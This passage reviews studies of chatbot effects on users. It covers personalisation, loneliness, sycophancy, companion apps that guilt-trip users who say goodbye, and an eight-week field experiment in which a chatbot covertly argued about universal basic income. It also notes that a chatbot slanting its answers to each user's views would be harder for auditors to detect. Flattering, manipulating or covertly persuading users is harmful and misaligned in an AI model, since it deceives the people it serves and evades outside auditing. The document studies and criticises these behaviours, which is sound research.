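In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people saw a chatbot that remembered them as slightly more like a friend, but its memory had little effect on most other measures. Personal information about users had also added little to persuasion in single political conversations.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind team, reports a trial mainly about personalisation. Participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user. Just under 10% of the 1,107 people who completed the first session dropped out, at similar rates in each group, and the analysis covered 992 people.

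Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it knew anything about them. Neither kind of personalisation made them feel closer to it or increased their regret about sharing information. Personalisation also didn't make them accept more of the impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, which involved finding new uses for a household object.

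Personalisation seemed to make people less willing to take advice after the first session. But the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. Later, the rate at which people disclosed personal details rose faster with that version, although they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. If this holds up, people may tell a chatbot with memory more than they realise.

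Most worryingly, participants whose chatbot had memory or no personalisation ended the study less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile were as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

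Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that chatbots caused the fall in comfort. Five days of thinking about strained relationships might have made people warier of confiding in anyone. The researchers measured a change in attitude but did not record whether participants later asked their friends for less advice, so any claim that they became isolated is an inference.

### Loneliness and heavy use

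An earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured isolation more directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants typed or used one of two kinds of voice chat, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Their loneliness and their contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the season.

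People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less in contact with other people at the end of the trial than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonely first and then used ChatGPT more.

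The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. On a four-point loneliness scale, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who typed, and people given personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own. These estimates compare people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. This makes them weaker evidence, because the voice versions led people to talk for longer, and comparing people with equal usage can therefore undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

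In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 2,539 people enrolled in the trial and 1,394 completed the four weeks. Exclusions for reasons such as missed surveys and low usage reduced the sample to 981. Excluding light users probably removed people who had lost interest in the chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

Shi and colleagues found a clearer effect in the same trial when they asked participants whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. Over the month, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people given personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3, while neither changed much among people given impersonal topics. The researchers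 assigned topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the difference. These were stated preferences, though, and the researchers did not check whom participants talked to afterwards.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more of other people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing.

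This study gives better evidence that chatbot use can cause some loneliness than the OpenAI and MIT trial does, but it also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus while the one-day group got less than $6. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not finish. If less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to leave, the ban would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but no adjustment can fully account for people who leave for unknown reasons.

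The benefit was no greater for people who normally used AI for more hours a day, though it was greater for those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall. The first finding fits poorly with the idea that each extra hour makes a person lonelier. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the ban they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. If that explains the benefit, a completely honest chatbot could make people lonelier without persuading them of anything, because they would ask it practical questions instead of asking people they know.

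Dedicated companion apps may have different effects, but the longer-term evidence on them is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with the characters to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 37% answered the second survey, though the researchers used a statistical correction for dropout. The correction can't settle whether the companionship or the lower wellbeing came first, because the users chose to use the app themselves, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more.

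### Flattery and the wish to be right

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sycophancy and warmth often occur together. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector, the more relationship-seeking versions of the model were also more sycophantic, so some of the attachment they measured could be a response to flattery.

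Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every post they chose, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. This selection made the human rate zero, so the general requests give a fairer comparison. Even there, the human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and a close friend might endorse the user's actions more often.

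Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
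|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies as about 9% better and were more willing to use it again. This gives developers a reason to leave sycophancy in, since they train models partly on users' ratings. It also makes it harder for users to protect themselves, because participants gave higher ratings to the advice that misled them. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain their effect.

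Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own conduct and whether they intended to apologise or make amends, but not whether they did so. Part of the harm is therefore inferred. Each participant had only one conversation or read only one reply, so the experiments provide no evidence about heavy use, and dropout between sessions could not affect the results.

It is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. In the imagined conflicts, the other AI told participants that they were in the wrong, so criticism may have made them more willing to apologise while flattery changed little. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic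 chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's team measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that a lack of criticism may matter more than added praise.

The same team then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People in three groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had none. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to do harm when the user may be making a mistake. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups and 10% of those in the fourth group dropped out, a difference that could be due to chance.

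People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood without effort raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. Their analysis supports this, since satisfaction was lower where the chatbot came closer to making people feel as understood as their friends did. But the researchers did not randomly assign that feeling, so something else could explain the link.

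All participants in the chatbot groups had the same number of sessions, so differences in how much they chose to use the chatbot cannot explain the result. The harm the trial measured was a small drop in satisfaction, and it found no sign that participants withdrew from other people. It is unknown whether the drop would grow over a year or whether people would get used to flattery, as Kirk's participants got used to warmth.

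Letting people choose may not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Guilt when the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In the studies above, the chatbots did not try to stop anyone from leaving. The paper includes an audit of apps and an experiment on people, which support different conclusions.

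For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat with the companion and then say goodbye. Human coders sorted the companions' replies into six kinds of manipulation. In one, the companion implies that the user is hurting it by abandoning it, and in another, it presses the user to answer a question before leaving. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), five of the six apps used such tactics, including guilt, fear of missing out and describing the companion as physically holding the user back.

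The audit is evidence about propensity, and it supports a charge of process harm. Because it involved no real users, it can't show that anyone stayed longer or felt worse. Real users may also see these tactics less often than a simulated user does, as happened in Google DeepMind's experiments on hidden goals. And the audit doesn't show whether the guilt trips came from a company's instructions or from stories and scripts in the model's training data.

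In the experiment, which used a sample of the general population, the manipulative farewells significantly increased how much people engaged with the chatbot after they had tried to leave. This shows that the tactics can work, but extra engagement is not itself a harm. A person might send another message out of guilt or curiosity, or to tell the chatbot to stop. Most people in a general sample also don't have an AI companion, so long-term users may react differently.

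The experiment provides causal evidence about whether users stay a little longer, not about whether they become dependent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

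## A field experiment on covert persuasion in everyday use

In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland, who had run the Yale experiment on trusted sources, tried to explain why experiments often changed people's opinions while surveys found that the mass media changed few. He thought both results could be right, because the two methods study different situations. An experimenter gives the message to everyone in the room, usually picks a topic on which opinions can move, and measures opinions soon afterwards. At home, people tend to choose messages they already agree with, and they talk about them with friends and family.

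Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effects of reading facts in a survey with the effects of real announcements of the same facts. In 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, warned that its finances were getting worse. Shortly before the announcement, Barabas and Jerit gave some people the main facts in a survey. They also measured public opinion before and after the announcement, and made a similar comparison for a new citizenship test. Reading the facts in a survey changed what people knew and thought. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had probably seen the news coverage, but less than the surveys did and sometimes in the opposite direction.

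In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) tested the same newspaper stories in a lab and in a field experiment. They invited 6,000 voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, to a computer lab, where some of those who came read the stories. They assigned another 6,000 to the field experiment, and half of these received a free Sunday newspaper at home. The stories had larger effects in the lab, where people had few distractions, knew that researchers were studying them, and answered questions within minutes.

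Real political campaigns also persuade few people. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, including nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, which they treat as zero. Contact before those two months sometimes worked, but the effect faded by election day. But campaigns moved votes by about 3 percentage points on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them.

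Advertisements have small effects even when people are certain to see them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, showed advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to survey participants in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the change in voting intentions could be due to chance. Chatbots have much larger effects in similar surveys, but their average effect in everyday life also depends on how many people they reach:

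average effect on all users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

Most experiments on chatbots measure only the effect on people who have the conversation. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only 2% of users have one, the average user moves by 0.2 points. *Exposure*, a review of public health campaigns, concludes that how much exposure a campaign gets predicts its success better than the quality of its messages.

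### Eight weeks of ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment that measured both parts of the formula. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and a phone app, so they could change the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences.

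Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income when an opening arose | A neutral chat about autumn |
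| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | A neutral chat about autumn |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income |

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular government payment to everyone, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change and because it bears on everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote UBI. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

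The model had a covert instruction to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted. If a second AI model judged that a closing paragraph brought up UBI in a forced way, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Someone asking about a career change might read a passing remark that a basic income would make the risk easier to take.

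The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and let them choose the topics. In each group, 81% answered the final survey, 2,566 people in all. The survey included an overt persuasion chat, and respondents rated three statements about UBI before and after it. The ratings before the chat show the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and those after it show the effect of the chat.

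| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for or against $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences about UBI in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

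The single overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight covert weeks. It is unclear whether covert persuasion had any effect. The margin of error for the 0.034 SD estimate runs from zero to 0.069. The estimate is statistically significant on the preregistered test, which counted only movement towards the chatbot's side, but it would be borderline on a stricter two-sided test. The change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed an effect, and the estimates did not grow over time.

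### How much of the gap rarity explains

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of them. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and used the home page to suggest conversations about money. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned at least once.

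Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguing the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation that did argue it by 51 percentage points. The effect on the people reached is therefore roughly:

0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

People who never had such a conversation can't have moved because of it, so if only about half the group had one, that half must have moved about twice as much, on average, as the group as a whole. This calculation assumes that hedged mentions had no effect. If they had some, the true figure for the people reached is lower than 0.07 SD.

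Rarity cut the covert effect by about half, but the people who were reached also moved only about a fifth as much as people did after an overt conversation. If they had moved as much (0.36 SD), the covert group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, rather than the observed 0.034 SD.

Much of the remaining difference is probably due to how little the chatbot said about UBI in covert conversations. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an overt one. People whom the chatbot reached had two or three covert conversations on average, so they probably still read less about UBI in total than people did in a single overt conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive, and a chatbot can't make many claims or answer many objections in one or two sentences.

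The gap between opponents and supporters of UBI also suggests that delivery mattered. Covert persuasion moved opponents by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD. Greater resistance among supporters doesn't explain this, because the overt conversation moved them by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD. But the chatbot had more trouble working in arguments against UBI, and often praised the policy before criticising it.

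The models could persuade. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single assigned conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Fresh effects and old ones

Timing may exaggerate the tenfold gap. Participants rated UBI immediately after the overt conversation, but days or weeks after most of the covert ones. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed the 24% of participants who had written something that gave the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey. In this group, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. When they widened the window to a week, it fell to 0.09 SD. The comparison is only suggestive, because these participants differ from the others in what they chose to discuss, but it is consistent with the effect of a brief mention fading quickly.

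The overt effect would probably have faded as well. The researchers planned to question everyone again four weeks later but cancelled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect had faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 0.14 SD would have been left after a month, which is twice the covert effect on those reached rather than five times.

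### More conversations without more effect

If covert persuasion works by repetition, people who encounter more of it should change their minds more. To test this, Velez and colleagues predicted each person's exposure from conversations held before the experiment, which the experiment could not have affected. They replayed those conversations with the persuasive instruction switched on and noted how often the chatbot raised UBI. They couldn't rely on a count of each person's actual persuasive conversations, because that count depends on what people choose to talk about.

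In the covert group, people with higher predicted exposure did have more persuasive conversations. The highest third averaged 1.87 each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. But the covert instruction had no larger effect on people with higher predicted exposure.

This is weaker evidence against an effect of repetition than it seems. If each conversation had contributed equally to the average effect of 0.034 SD, the highest third would have moved by about 0.05 SD and the lowest by about 0.02, a difference the experiment was too small to detect reliably. The result does count against the idea that a few extra mentions have a large cumulative effect, but it doesn't show what hundreds of mentions over several years would do.

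### A hidden goal on an assigned topic

An earlier experiment on the same platform helps separate the effect of hiding the goal from the effect of saying very little. In the third week, before the UBI experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to argue to half the participants that social media is good for mental health, without revealing that it had a side, and to give the other half a balanced account.

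The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD towards its position, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion on UBI. The effect was still 0.10 SD three weeks later, though the researchers had removed the instruction by then. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks and was too small to distinguish from zero after nine weeks.

As in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot persuaded people whose conversation was about the topic, even though its goal was hidden. The comparison with UBI is limited because the researchers had not registered this experiment in advance, the topic was different, and the control group also read about the benefits of social media. That reading probably made the effect look smaller than it would have in a comparison with no conversation.

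The change was clearest on statements about harm. Participants who had talked to the one-sided version were less inclined to agree that too much social media harms young people, or that scientists consider it harmful. The difference in beliefs about scientists' views was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. People may keep the impression that experts aren't worried about social media even after they forget the arguments they heard.

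### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group felt slightly more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it was biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). All four differences are between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The overt chat was much easier to recognise as persuasion. People who had it felt 1.55 SD more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn.

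Velez and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of a commercial deterrent. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, so more users would notice and some would leave. The overt conversation supports the claim that more users would notice, since it was both far more persuasive and far more obvious.

There is less evidence that users would leave. The covert group said they were less keen to continue, but they trusted the platform as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payment may have hidden a fall in use, since anyone who stopped would have lost money. Ordinary users might leave sooner, or might stay because all their work and past conversations are on the platform. It is also unclear whether a few people noticed the arguments about UBI and were annoyed, or many people were faintly suspicious.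 The difference matters to a company because even a few annoyed users could tell journalists about the covert persuasion.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. The evidence supports this conclusion for the threat they tested, a company that quietly adds a political instruction to a general-purpose chatbot. They chose a topic on which people should be easy to persuade, paid people to use the chatbot, and added features to create opportunities for persuasion, yet the effect was still tiny. Other topics would have given the chatbot fewer opportunities. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

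The effect would probably be even smaller in an election between parties. Politicians on both the left and the right have supported UBI, so users can't simply follow their party. In that respect, UBI is more like the ballot measures on which Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could change votes than the general elections in which campaigns mostly couldn't.

Several other features of the experiment could make covert persuasion look weaker than it is. Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction. They did not slant the sources the chatbot found through web search or train the models to persuade. Such training raised persuasiveness by up to half in the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The consent form also warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more wary. Users of a commercial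 chatbot get no such warning and may have relied on it for years, rather than the four weeks of the experiment.

A determined company could also tilt every answer that touches on politics a little to the left or right, rather than focus on a single issue. This would give it many more chances to influence users. Velez and colleagues reply that it would also give outsiders more chances to detect the bias by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions. That seems right for a chatbot that pushes everyone the same way. A chatbot that chose its side based on each user's opinions, as theirs did, would be harder to catch because auditors would have to pose as users with different opinions.

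The experiment is also about persuasion that users have not asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate to vote for starts the kind of conversation that survey experiments study. Such requests are rare, and Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most engaged and so the hardest to persuade. Survey experiments can't test this if they assign everyone to the same conversation. *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* found that random assignment hides differences between people who would choose different messages if they could. A better estimate would multiply the effect on people who start political conversations themselves by the number of such people.

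Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a very small average effect can decide a close election. But their margin of error for the yes-or-no question runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7, so the experiment can't show whether covert persuasion would have changed any votes.

### Health, money and companionship

The formula gives a different result when users bring up the subject themselves. If a user asks what to take for her insomnia, a chatbot that covertly promotes a supplement can make its whole reply about the product, instead of adding a passing remark when a conversation about the economy drifts towards it. The promotion then reaches almost everyone who asks. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, far more than any of the political topics.

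An average across all users is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users ask whether to stop taking a medicine, and slanted answers change the decision of one in ten of them. That is only 0.2% of all users, which would barely affect the average, but it is 2,000 people if the chatbot has a million users. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to study the users who asked and what happened to their health.

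A companion chatbot's influence may come from the warmth or flattery in every reply. Velez and colleagues tested an assistant that people used mostly for practical purposes, and they measured opinions of a policy and of the platform, not loneliness or dependence.

About half of the covert group received political arguments from an assistant that was hiding its purpose. Trying to persuade people this way could itself be a harm, even though the effect on their opinions was small.

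## How users understand the chatbot that is persuading them

If a chatbot mentions universal basic income while helping a user plan a career change, she may think it is being thorough or suspect that a company is using it to promote a policy. Most of the experiments described so far measured people's beliefs before and after a conversation but collected little information about what they thought they were talking to. Some communication scholars, who study how audiences interpret a message and its source, argue that researchers therefore miss much of how chatbots persuade.

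### What before-and-after ratings leave out

In the debunking experiment with conspiracy believers, one short prompt produced about 1.4 million words of chatbot replies. The treatment in such an experiment changes with what the participant types, which depends partly on how the participant understands the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues object that researchers still treat the chatbot as a fixed stimulus, the same for everyone. They name four aspects of participants' understanding of the chatbot that experiments seldom measure.

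| Aspect | Meaning | Example | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental model | A user's assumptions about what the chatbot knows, how it produces answers and whose interests it serves | "It has nothing to gain from my decision" | Ask before the conversation, or have users think aloud during it |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing human traits to the chatbot, good or bad | "It's patient" or "It's gullible" | Questionnaires before and after |
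| Folk theory | An everyday explanation of how such systems work | "It looks things up in a database of all knowledge" | Interviews |
| Epistemic literacy | The ability to judge where a machine-made claim comes from and how reliable it is | Looking for the source of a statistic | Record whether users check claims |

The first and third overlap, since people's picture of one chatbot draws on their ideas about AI in general. The second adds to the research on computers as social actors. That research mostly found that human-like traits build trust, but a user who thinks of a chatbot as a naive person has a reason to ignore it.

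If users' beliefs about a chatbot affect how much it persuades them, researchers may credit its arguments with an effect that depended on users thinking it knew everything. Wardle and colleagues therefore propose that researchers compare different prompts, publish the full prompt and model version, and decide in advance how they will sample and code transcripts. They also want longer studies, interviews with people who resisted, and research outside the English-speaking and wealthy countries where nearly all the evidence comes from. Because participants reveal their health worries and politics to the chatbot, they also propose rules on who may read the conversations.

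### How people resisted a debunking chatbot

The examples behind this agenda come from *"Stupid robot" or "enlightening, smart technology"?* (2026), in which Brown, Wardle and Scales analysed the public transcripts from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They studied how participants evaluated, engaged with and resisted the chatbot, using statistical modelling and thematic analysis (reading the conversations and grouping recurring kinds of remark). Resistance was central among the people most invested in their conspiracy theory.

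Some of these people treated the chatbot as gullible. One told the chatbot that it interpreted everything "as sunshine and rainbows", and another that it took anything in writing as the truth. Others thought its makers had given it a political slant, making claims like "All AI chatbots are programmed by liberals". Among those who said they were unconvinced, some reported only that they hadn't changed their minds, while others were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

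Wardle and colleagues quote these remarks without saying how many participants made similar ones, so it is unclear how common such reactions were. It is also unclear whether seeing the chatbot as naive made anyone harder to persuade, since people who were already determined to keep their beliefs may have called it naive for that reason.

An average hides reactions like these. Suppose that out of 100 people who believe a conspiracy theory, 60 lower their belief rating by 30 points, 30 don't change theirs, and 10 raise theirs by 10 points. The average falls by 17 points, and a paper that reports only this figure will make the chatbot look entirely successful. Anger may not be recorded at all, because participants rate their belief in the conspiracy theory and not the conversation. Wardle and colleagues worry that people who have a bad experience may also come to distrust chatbots on other subjects.

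*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) offers a little evidence that a chatbot may strengthen the beliefs of people who disagree with it. In conversations about public spending, a third of conservatives resisted a chatbot that argued for a decrease, and some participants who disagreed with their chatbot ended up with a more extreme version of their original preference. Some of them might have done so anyway, so only a comparison with a control group could show that the chatbot entrenched their views.

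The angriest people may also leave before anyone can measure their beliefs. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes 553 conversations between chatbots and people who had posted toxic comments online. In at least a quarter of these, each side sent no more than one message. The researchers read 150 conversations closely and found that some people thought the chatbots were condescending or annoying and especially resisted attempts to share stories or community norms.

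Transcripts also have gaps, since they contain only what people chose to type. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers searched the messages of 1,500 participants for phrases that openly expressed disagreement, and only 10% had used one. The chats were short, and many of the others may have disagreed silently or in words the search missed.

### Arguing less with an AI

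One participant in the debunking experiment told the chatbot, "I can't argue with a computer." Experiments by Geoff Tomaino and a colleague suggest that many people feel this way, and that the feeling makes them easier to persuade.

In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

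When people thought they were talking to an AI, they openly disagreed less often, used fewer negatives and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that it couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind, and so put less effort into arguing when they think they have no chance. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, so they lose that benefit when they argue less.

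The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. They told some participants that the AI could be persuaded, and gave others the goal of persuading their partner. Both changes made people argue more with the AI and reduced its advantage. In the third test, participants read a message they couldn't reply to, and the AI lost its advantage. This fits with *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which found that labeling written messages made no clear difference to how persuasive they were.

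These tests support the explanation much more strongly than a correlation between arguing and persuasion would, but they don't rule out every alternative. For example, someone who learns that an AI can be talked out of its position may also think it less authoritative, and be less persuaded for that reason. Tomaino's account gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the advantage could be large or small.

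The furious conspiracy believers also thought they could not argue with the computer, yet they didn't become more receptive. The same belief about a chatbot may lead someone with a mild preference about exercise to listen, but lead someone with a theory they care deeply about to give up on the conversation.

### When the AI label makes no difference, or hurts

Two other teams also varied what people thought they were talking to while a language model wrote all the replies, but they got different results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 people who distrusted the Covid-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about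 the pandemic.

| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human partner | Who persuaded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion, such as when to exercise | Another participant | The supposed AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | An "expert" | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Covid-19 conspiracy theories | A student, a journalist or a trainee social worker | The supposed human |

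In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5, whatever label the chatbot had. Making it write more like a human had no clear effect either. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuades people through facts and evidence, and that a human expert who could produce the same facts as calmly would be equally persuasive. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they varied the label and the tone but not the facts.

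Tomaino's results and those of Boissin and colleagues can both be right. Tomaino compared an AI with an ordinary participant, whom people might hope to win over. Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an expert, whom few people expect to win over, so their participants may have had equally little reason to argue with either partner. The participants' wording supports this: those who thought they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary, but their use of the connecting words that build arguments did not clearly differ. If the label didn't change how much people argued, then under Tomaino's explanation it shouldn't have changed how much they were persuaded.

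How well arguing back protects a person may also depend on the subject. Someone who prefers evening exercise knows as much about her own habits as anyone, and the reasons she thinks of are likely to be good ones. Arguing back would protect her better than it would protect someone who believes that a government staged an attack, because that belief relies on claims that evidence can contradict, and each objection gives the chatbot something to rebut.

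Ballot and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Tomaino's. They expected the AI label to increase persuasion, but belief fell by about 7 points under that label and by about 13 when people thought they were talking to a human. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants reported about as much counterarguing with the supposed AI as with the supposed human, but they rated the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom. Seeing the AI as less neutral could explain part of the gap, but participants gave these ratings after it had contradicted them for three rounds, so some may have called it biased because it disagreed with them.

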